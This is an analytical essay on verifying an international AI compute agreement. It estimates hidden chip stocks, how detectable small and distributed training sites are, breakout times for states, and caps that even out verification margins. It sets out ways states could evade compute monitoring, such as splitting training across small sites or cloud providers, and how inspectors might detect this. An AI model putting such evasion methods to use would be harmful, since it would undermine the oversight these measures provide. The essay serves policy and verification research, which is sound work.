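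Most of these owners must be small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. If that is true of their chips, those 15 had less than 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Tesla had another 120,000. Subtracting these and the smuggled chips from the 3.4 million leaves at least 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI used, whose owners can't be identified from public figures.

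The *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a neocloud, lists more than 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centers, an average of about 20 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had installed about 781,000 H100e by then, or about 18,000 per site. Nscale, a neocloud that filed for a stock-market listing in September, has much smaller sites. It had installed 25,000 GPUs and had five working facilities, an average of 5,000 GPUs each (Deutscher 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). At CoreWeave's average, 3.4 million H100e would fill about 190 sites. At 1,000 per site, which may be closer to the actual figure for universities and ordinary businesses, they would fill 3,400.

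Four of Nscale's five facilities are in buildings it shares with other organizations. An inspector who measured the power going into such a building would be measuring the other organizations' machines too. Nscale's planned West Virginia campus, where Anthropic has rented about 460 megawatts, will generate all its own electricity, so there will be no utility bills to compare with the company's records.

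A small neocloud can also grow large quickly. Nscale's filing lists 461,000 "active and contracted GPUs", more than 18 times the number it had installed. CoreWeave's active power doubled to over 1.7 gigawatts in the first nine months of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The company has contracts for another 2.9 gigawatts. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, so inspectors would need permission from several more governments.

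Some neoclouds may not survive. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about how much these companies have borrowed. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's interest bill was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income. If a neocloud failed, its lenders would probably sell the chips. They could easily find buyers at the moment, since CoreWeave says the prices it charges for its older GPUs rose by 30 to 50 percent in one quarter. Inspectors would then have to trace tens of thousands of chips to new owners, some perhaps abroad.

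### Why small sites are harder to find

MIRI judges that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It considers 1,000 chips an unclear case and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The table lists these judgments with the power needs and cost of H100 clusters of each size. The power figures are based on 1,472 watts per H100 for computing equipment, which Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's filings, and the costs are for the chips alone.

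| H100s at the site | Power | Cost of the chips | MIRI's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 147 MW | $3.4 billion | Easy |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | $340 million | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | $34 million | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | $3.4 million | Hard below this size |

A site that draws 147 megawatts needs a large grid connection or its own power plant. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so the site also needs long rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Building it takes many months and involves permits, contractors and heavy machinery. But a hundred H100s fit in 13 servers, which an existing building may be able to power and cool.

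Large purchases also attract more attention than small ones. An order for $3.4 million is one of thousands, but few organizations spend $3.4 billion on chips, and when one does, its suppliers, banks and investors all know about it.

More people also work at a large site, and any of them might report a violation. If each of $n$ people who know about it has a probability $q$ of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, the probability of at least one report is

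$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, an illustrative value, the probability is about 10 percent for a staff of 10 and 87 percent for a staff of 200.

Independent estimates suggest that finding a data center is easier than knowing what is in it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70 percent confidence. This was probably an undercount, because it missed some Chinese and corporate facilities. A utility can see a 10-megawatt load, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it cannot tell from the load's size alone whether the building contains AI chips.

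Inspectors looking for smaller clusters would have many more buildings to rule out. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges can draw similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, at the smallest scale, an outside observer cannot distinguish a site by its power use. If 25 teams of inspectors could each check one building per working day, they would need 53 days for 1,325 buildings but almost five years for 30,000.

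Epoch AI, which maps data centers, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that sites below 100 megawatts are reported less often and could add up to a significant amount of compute. By the table's figures, 100 megawatts is enough for 68,000 H100s. This is less encouraging than MIRI's judgment, but the two views are compatible because MIRI has intelligence agencies in mind, while Epoch AI uses permits and commercial satellite images. Together they imply that the public, and governments without good satellites, could miss sites that the United States or China would find.

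Better chips will make the same amount of computing harder to find because they use less power. Epoch AI estimates that a B300, with its share of the server and other equipment, needs 2,258 watts, which is about 900 watts per H100e. A site with 10,000 H100e needs 15 megawatts if it uses H100s but about 9 if it uses B300s.

### Honest owners and secretive states

Most small owners have no reason to hide. A university with 200 H100s, for example, has bought them openly, and its researchers name them in their papers. If the law required registration, most such owners would comply, as most drivers do with vehicle registration. Some would forget or refuse, but officials could compare the register with sellers' customer lists and make warranties, repairs or new purchases conditional on registering. Registering so many owners would be tedious but not especially difficult, because each would have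 few chips to report.

A registration law doesn't work against a government that hides chips, because that government runs the register. MIRI acknowledges that international oversight of a country's search for small clusters might not provide enough assurance if the government undermined the search.

Registering honest owners, even those who pose no danger, would still help to expose a dishonest state. If thousands of clusters are unregistered because nobody asked their owners to register them, finding one more is little evidence of cheating. Once almost all the honest owners have registered, an undeclared cluster is suspicious in itself, and intelligence agencies have far fewer sites to investigate.

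### Training one model at many sites

If developers could train a large model only in one large cluster, an agreement could ignore most small sites. Ordinary training does need such a cluster. As *Agora* (2026) explains, a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide it among many chips. They also run several copies of the model on different data. After every step, the chips combine what each copy has learned into one update and apply it to all the copies, which keeps them identical. The chips exchange so much data that, without careful design, they spend more time communicating than computing.

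Distributed training reduces how often the sites have to communicate. In one common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange the changes they have made, average them and continue from the result. If sending an update takes $t_{\text{send}}$, and the sites train for $t_{\text{train}}$ between exchanges and stop while they send, they lose

$$\frac{t_{\text{send}}}{t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{send}}}$$

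of their time. A model with 72 billion parameters (internal numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second needs 19 minutes to send. Exchanging updates every few seconds would be hopeless at that speed. If the sites trained for three hours between exchanges, they would lose about 10 percent of their time.

Developers who split training across small clusters would also lose some of the benefit of their computing. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging very different copies produces a worse model than keeping them synchronized. Exchanging updates more often limits the drift but means more waiting. Developers can reduce the time lost to waiting by compressing the updates or by computing while sending them.

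Memory limits how small each site can be. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a full copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Newer methods weaken this limit by giving each site only part of the model. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes one that trained a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The result was comparable to a centrally trained model, and the method also matched central training for a 7-billion-parameter model.

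Another way to divide a model is to give each site a few of its layers and pass intermediate results from site to site. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports a public run in 2025 that divided a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way. It also cites earlier work showing that this approach becomes more efficient as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer roughly doubles the data a site must pass on but quadruples the computation, so the connection slows the work less.

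### The largest runs so far

The largest public training run over the internet is probably that of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reports that the run substantially exceeded earlier ones in both model size and computing. INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, which was still in training, had 40 billion.

Even Covenant-72B was tiny beside frontier runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. INTELLECT-1 used a trillion tokens, so it took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If Covenant-72B used a similar number, it took

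$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{12} \approx 4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, roughly a thousandth of a frontier run of $5 \times 10^{26}$. About 170 H100s in one room, at half their peak 8-bit speed, could have done the same work in a month. On these figures, the record grew about sevenfold in 16 months. Frontier training probably grew sixfold in that time, so the gap hardly changed, though two runs are too few to establish a trend.

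The loss of quality at this scale seems modest. Covenant-72B performed about as well as centrally trained models such as LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA, although those are now old. Nobody has publicly trained a model near frontier size over ordinary internet connections, so the loss at that size is unknown. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, a survey published in October 2026, finds that most existing systems solve only one part of the problem, such as dividing the model or combining the updates.

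Covenant-72B let anyone take part without approval, so it had to cope with unknown participants and ordinary internet connections. A government could use identical chips, its own staff and fast private cables. A determined state could therefore probably do more than the public record shows, but a secret project would have to avoid the open recruitment that made Covenant-72B possible.

### Monitoring sites or tracking chips

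Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors cannot safely ignore small data centers, because training can be distributed across many of them. Without an agreement, they expect most large training runs to stay in a few large data centers, where training is cheapest. An agreement that banned large runs would give a violator a reason to spread the work over smaller sites. MIRI considers a single site with 100,000 chips easy to find, but if those chips were split equally among twenty sites, each site would have 5,000 chips and need only about 7 megawatts.

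Splitting a project up also gives the other parties more chances to discover it. If each of the twenty sites independently has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the probability that at least one is found is 88 percent. At 2 percent per site, it is 33 percent. Finding one site would prove a violation if the agreement required states to declare small clusters, as MIRI's limit of 16 chips would. Under a limit of 10,000 chips, all twenty sites could be legal until someone showed that they were working together.

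That is difficult to show from connection speed alone, because the one-gigabit link in the example above is far below MIRI's 25-gigabit threshold for counting chips as one cluster. MIRI's draft also covers chips on slower links if they share a job, but inspectors would need evidence that they do. Inspectors might get it by monitoring network traffic for patterns typical of large training runs, an option Koopmanschap and Barten list. Sites that train together have to keep exchanging large updates, so a project that is hard to detect from its power use may still be detectable from its network traffic.

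The usual reply is to track chips instead of buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this partly because of distributed training: if 100,000 chips are missing from the records, inspectors can notice the gap whether the chips are in one building or twenty. This answers most of the objection for new chips, which inspectors could register at the factory. It is less convincing for the millions of chips already sold, particularly those in the remainder, where the records are worst. A register of advanced AI chips also wouldn't cover consumer GPUs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes an early project in which volunteers used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days. A standard server with eight data-center GPUs would have taken over three months. But the run was very small, and matching 100,000 H100s this way would take an enormous number of consumer GPUs.

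Tracking also does not show whether declared chips at separate sites are training a forbidden model together. Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on connections between groups of chips would hinder such training by slowing communication between sites. At 10 megabits a second, the 144-gigabyte update from the earlier example would take 32 hours to send. Compression would shorten that time, so the parties would have to review the limit as training methods improved.

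Rented chips need a different check, because a customer could divide a job among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist call splitting or modifying work to avoid regulation "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. They propose a way for cloud providers to detect it using information they could realistically have, and find that it works efficiently against a range of evasion strategies. They also examine how future changes in AI workloads could make the method fail. When a job is split across different clouds, someone has to combine the providers' records. Five hyperscalers could do this fairly easily, but 209 providers in many countries would probably need a legal duty to report and a common format.

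## How quickly a state could break out

Whether the chips outside the big companies could support a breakout depends on time as well as the number of chips. The fourth premise also leaves out a state's declared chips, which its government could seize openly.

### Training time on hidden chips

The formula behind MIRI's limit of 16 chips also gives the breakout time $T$ for a hidden stock:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

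As before, $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of chips and $u$ the utilization, while $s$ is each chip's peak speed. For an H100 at half speed, $s \times u$ is about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Suppose a state hid 1 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100e and wanted to complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known training run. It would need

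$$T = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{200{,}000 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

With 0.1 percent of the stock, the run would take about 290 days, and with 0.01 percent about eight years.

Recent frontier models may need much less training than this. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and often far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these include models that advanced the frontier. The disclosure surprised people who had extrapolated from past growth. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a successor to Grok 4 one year later would have taken $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations.

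In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that a larger model due to start training in January 2027 would take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$.

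| Operations in the run | Example | 200,000 H100e (1%) | 20,000 H100e (0.1%) | 2,000 H100e (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 6 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 | 17 days | 174 days | 4.8 years |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Grok 4 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ | Nesov's guess for the 2027 model | 87 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |

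Nesov assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which halves an H100's speed, so the times in those two rows could be twice as long. But the stock of chips has grown. One percent of 50 million H100e is 500,000, which could complete $10^{26}$ operations in a little over two days.

### Algorithms, existing models and experiments

Better algorithms reduce $C$. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, a state with 2,000 hidden chips has no reason to start an eight-year run today. A run that would take $T_0$ years now takes $T_0/3^w$ years if the state waits $w$ years, so it finishes after

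$$w + \frac{T_0}{3^w}$$

years. This total is smallest when the run itself takes $1/\ln 3$ years, or about 11 months. The state would do best to wait two years and then train for 11 months, finishing in under three years. Epoch AI has used similar reasoning about opportunity cost to estimate how long a training run is worth continuing.

The shortcut works only if someone keeps improving the algorithms and the state learns about the improvements. For this reason, MIRI's agreement would restrict research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues also warn that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size would shorten a 290-day run to 40 days.

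Plan A would instead publish new algorithms, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If methods developed in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, matching Fable 5.0 would still take $10^{26}$ operations, and matching a stronger model would take more.

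An agreement could also limit a measure closer to capability than the number of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. A loss limit would account for better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on operations does not. However, inspectors could measure the loss only of models they knew about, so they would still have to find hidden chips.

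A state can save more time by starting from an existing model. If the permitted model took $C_0$ operations to train and the state can simply continue its training, only $C - C_0$ remain. For a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, starting from a model trained with $10^{26}$ would save a fifth of the computation, while starting from one trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ would save four-fifths and cut the 29 days to 6. A limit set just below the dangerous level would therefore leave little warning time. The saving would be smaller if the dangerous model had to be larger than the permitted one, because the state would then have to train much of it from scratch.

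A rival may not know how capable a state's AI already is when a breakout begins. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company has not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

Experiments lengthen a breakout because developers use far more compute to find out how to train a model than to train it. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it found the same pattern at other laboratories. It also thinks that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more. The difference between a final run and a developer's total compute use can be large. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, equivalent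 to about 1.19 million H100s, could in theory complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in under a day, yet Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

If the final run is a fraction $f$ of all the compute a project needs, the breakout time becomes

$$T = \frac{C}{f \times N \times s \times u}$$

If $f$ is 10 percent, an illustrative value, a project built around a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations needs $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in total. The state with 200,000 hidden chips would then need 290 days instead of 29, and the state with 20,000 would need about eight years.

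A state that only wanted to reproduce a known model could skip most of the experiments, especially if it had stolen the method, but a state trying to surpass the best existing models could not. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, which implies roughly 870,000 H100e for research by the end of the year. A secret project with 200,000 H100e would have less than a quarter of that. It would also need skilled staff, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to this research.

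### Open breakout from declared chips

A state could also break out openly by leaving the agreement, expelling the inspectors and ordering its companies to use their declared chips for forbidden training. Stargate Abilene, with about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, could complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 11 days. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei's Horinger site implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, enough to complete the same run in 5 days.

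The government could run the experiments elsewhere at the same time, since they do not all have to share a cluster. At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100e. If the government redirected all of those chips to the experiments, they could perform all $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in about four days. A real project would take longer, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next, but chips would no longer be the main constraint.

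Critics could object that concentrated ownership makes an open breakout faster. Washington would need to give orders to only five companies instead of hundreds, and those five already have the staff and networks to carry them out. Since the leading developers use only about half of the world's working chips, a government could also assign other chips to their work without interrupting it.

The objection is correct about speed, but the size of the sites matters more than the small number of owners. Even if Abilene belonged to a company that owned nothing else, the government could start an 11-day run there with one order. Splitting up the hyperscalers would slow the experiments somewhat but barely affect the final run.

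Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips might make breakout time too short. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal would keep the chips so that people can keep using today's models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough.

The main reply to the objection is that everyone would notice an open breakout at once, because expelling inspectors would reveal it. It would also be hard for a state to misuse the chips in secret while inspectors remained. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes tests in which a power meter detected, within a day, most training runs disguised as ordinary use.

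Detecting a breakout does not stop it, however, because the violating government controls the buildings and their power supply. Scher and colleagues would use verification to expose covert violations, and export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, direct disruption to stop overt ones. Sanctions would have little effect on a training run that finishes in 11 days.

States could slow an open breakout by making declared chips take longer to convert. If operators kept chips in small groups with slow connections between them, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, a violating government would have to rewire a site before training on it. If rewiring took 60 days, an invented figure, the breakout at Abilene would take 71 days instead of 11. If the data centers were in third countries, the government would also have to seize them first.

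### The time left to respond

What matters to the other parties is breakout time minus detection time. For an open breakout, detection time is close to zero. For hidden chips it is uncertain, so an agreement has to aim for a probability. If inspectors and intelligence agencies find a secret project after $\tau$ days on average, and are equally likely to find it on any day, the chance that it finishes unnoticed is

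$$e^{-T/\tau}$$

The average detection time $\tau$ must be at most $T/2.3$ to find nine in ten projects before they finish. The table gives this limit for a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, excluding experiments.

| Route | H100e | Breakout time | Detection time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 200,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| Hidden | 20,000 | 290 days | 126 days | 164 days |
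| Hidden | 2,000 | 8 years | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Open, at Abilene | 510,000 | 11 days | 0 days | 11 days |
| Open, at Colossus 2 | 1.2 million | 5 days | 0 days | 5 days |

For hidden chips, the table shows the slowest average detection time that meets the nine-in-ten standard. Actual inspectors might not meet that standard. Even so, a hidden stock of 20,000 chips could leave the other parties months to respond, while an open breakout would leave them days.

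The figures for hidden chips assume that the secret site is ready to use. If a state began building it after signing the agreement, construction would add many months in which others could find it. The most dangerous hidden site is one that exists before the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, but that this may change as governments come to see AI as strategically important.

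A state could also combine the two routes by doing its experiments in secret and then seizing a declared site for the final run. With 200,000 hidden chips, the experiments in the earlier example would take about 260 days. If nobody discovered them, the other parties would see only the last 5 or 11 days of the project, so a hidden cluster can be dangerous even if it never trains the final model.

The response takes time too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and requires that detection and response together take less time than the cheating side needs to overtake the side that is still pausing. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.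 These times are longer than the formula's because the follower has to do research as well as train a model.

Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the time a follower needs to catch up falls. A follower that started to cheat after one year would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. With illustrative payoffs for the governments, both sides would find an agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months. That period would fall to 10.9 months if the response took two months to organize, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months.

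Gan also distinguishes deterring violations from preventing them. In the example, a 32 percent chance of catching the violator in time is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a state that regarded a single breakout as catastrophic would want much faster detection.

A government that discovered a breakout might not respond to it. In Gan's model, the response is to resume development, which starts a race. When Gan uses the risks of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. This result depends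 heavily on the assumed risk, but it weakens the reply that an open breakout would be seen at once.

### Margins between unequal parties

The United States and China would enter an agreement with very different stocks of AI chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. With a world stock of 50 million H100e, the United States would have 36 million and China 5 million. A 5 percent counting error in each country could conceal 1.8 million H100e in the United States and 250,000 in China. Using only these concealed chips, the United States would need 32 days to complete the project of $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations, including experiments, and China would need 231 days.

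The errors would probably differ, however, because outsiders find China's chips harder to count. If inspections left a 20 percent error in that count, China, the smaller party, could hide 1 million H100e and break out in 58 days. If detection took 30 days on both sides, there would be 2 days to respond to a violation by the larger party and 28 days to respond to one by China.

These are the shortest possible times, because they assume a state has hidden as many chips as the error allows and can use them all. At about 900 watts each, 1.8 million H100e would need 1.6 gigawatts, so the state would have to spread them across many sites to avoid notice.

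The table compares several ways to even out the margins. The open figures assume that a government redirects its entire declared stock.

| Arrangement | Hidden, larger party | Hidden, smaller party | Open, larger party | Open, smaller party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 32 days | 58 days | 1.6 days | 12 days |
| Equal caps of 5 million; error shrinks with the stock | 231 days | 58 days | 12 days | 12 days |
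| Equal caps of 5 million; old error remains | 32 days | 58 days | 12 days | 12 days |
| Caps of 20 million and 5 million; error shrinks with the stock | 58 days | 58 days | 2.9 days | 12 days |
| Consolidation of the remainder, no caps | 80 days | 116 days | 1.6 days | 12 days |

Equal caps would even out the parties' open breakout times only if the larger party destroyed its surplus chips or moved them beyond its own reach, since it could bring stored chips back into use. The effect on hidden chips depends on the source of the counting error. If the error comes from false entries in the declaration, a smaller declaration hides fewer chips, and the larger party's hidden breakout time rises to 231 days. If it comes from uncertainty about how many chips the party acquired in the past, giving up 31 million declared chips does not reduce the 1.8 million that may be undeclared.

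Equal caps would remove the leading side's numerical advantage and also shorten the time it has to respond. In Gan's model, a follower that relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Negotiators could equalize the hidden margins by setting each side's cap in inverse proportion to its error. A cap of 20 million H100e with a 5 percent error and a cap of 5 million with a 20 percent error both leave a margin of 1 million. The party with the smaller cap would also have a reason to admit more inspectors, because reducing its error to 10 percent would let its cap rise to 10 million without changing the margin. But this assumes that errors shrink with the stock and that the parties agree on their size. It also leaves the larger party with four times as many chips for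 an open breakout, since no pair of caps can equalize both the hidden margins and the declared stocks while the errors differ.

Further consolidation would make the count of each side's chips more accurate without changing the total. Suppose small and unnamed owners hold 17 percent of the larger party's stock, as they do of the world's, and the error is 20 percent for their chips and 2 percent for the rest, which gives the overall 5 percent used above. If moving the small owners' chips into monitored sites cut their error to 2 percent, the larger party could hide 720,000 H100e and would need 80 days to break out. If the smaller party's error were halved to 10 percent, it would need 116 days. With detection in 30 days, the time left to respond would rise to 50 days for the larger party's breakout and 86 days for the smaller party's, which is still unequal.

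This improvement assumes that the uncertain chips belong to honest owners who would hand them over. A government that had hidden 500,000 chips would not deliver them to a monitored site. In that case, consolidation would help only by leaving inspectors fewer other places to search.
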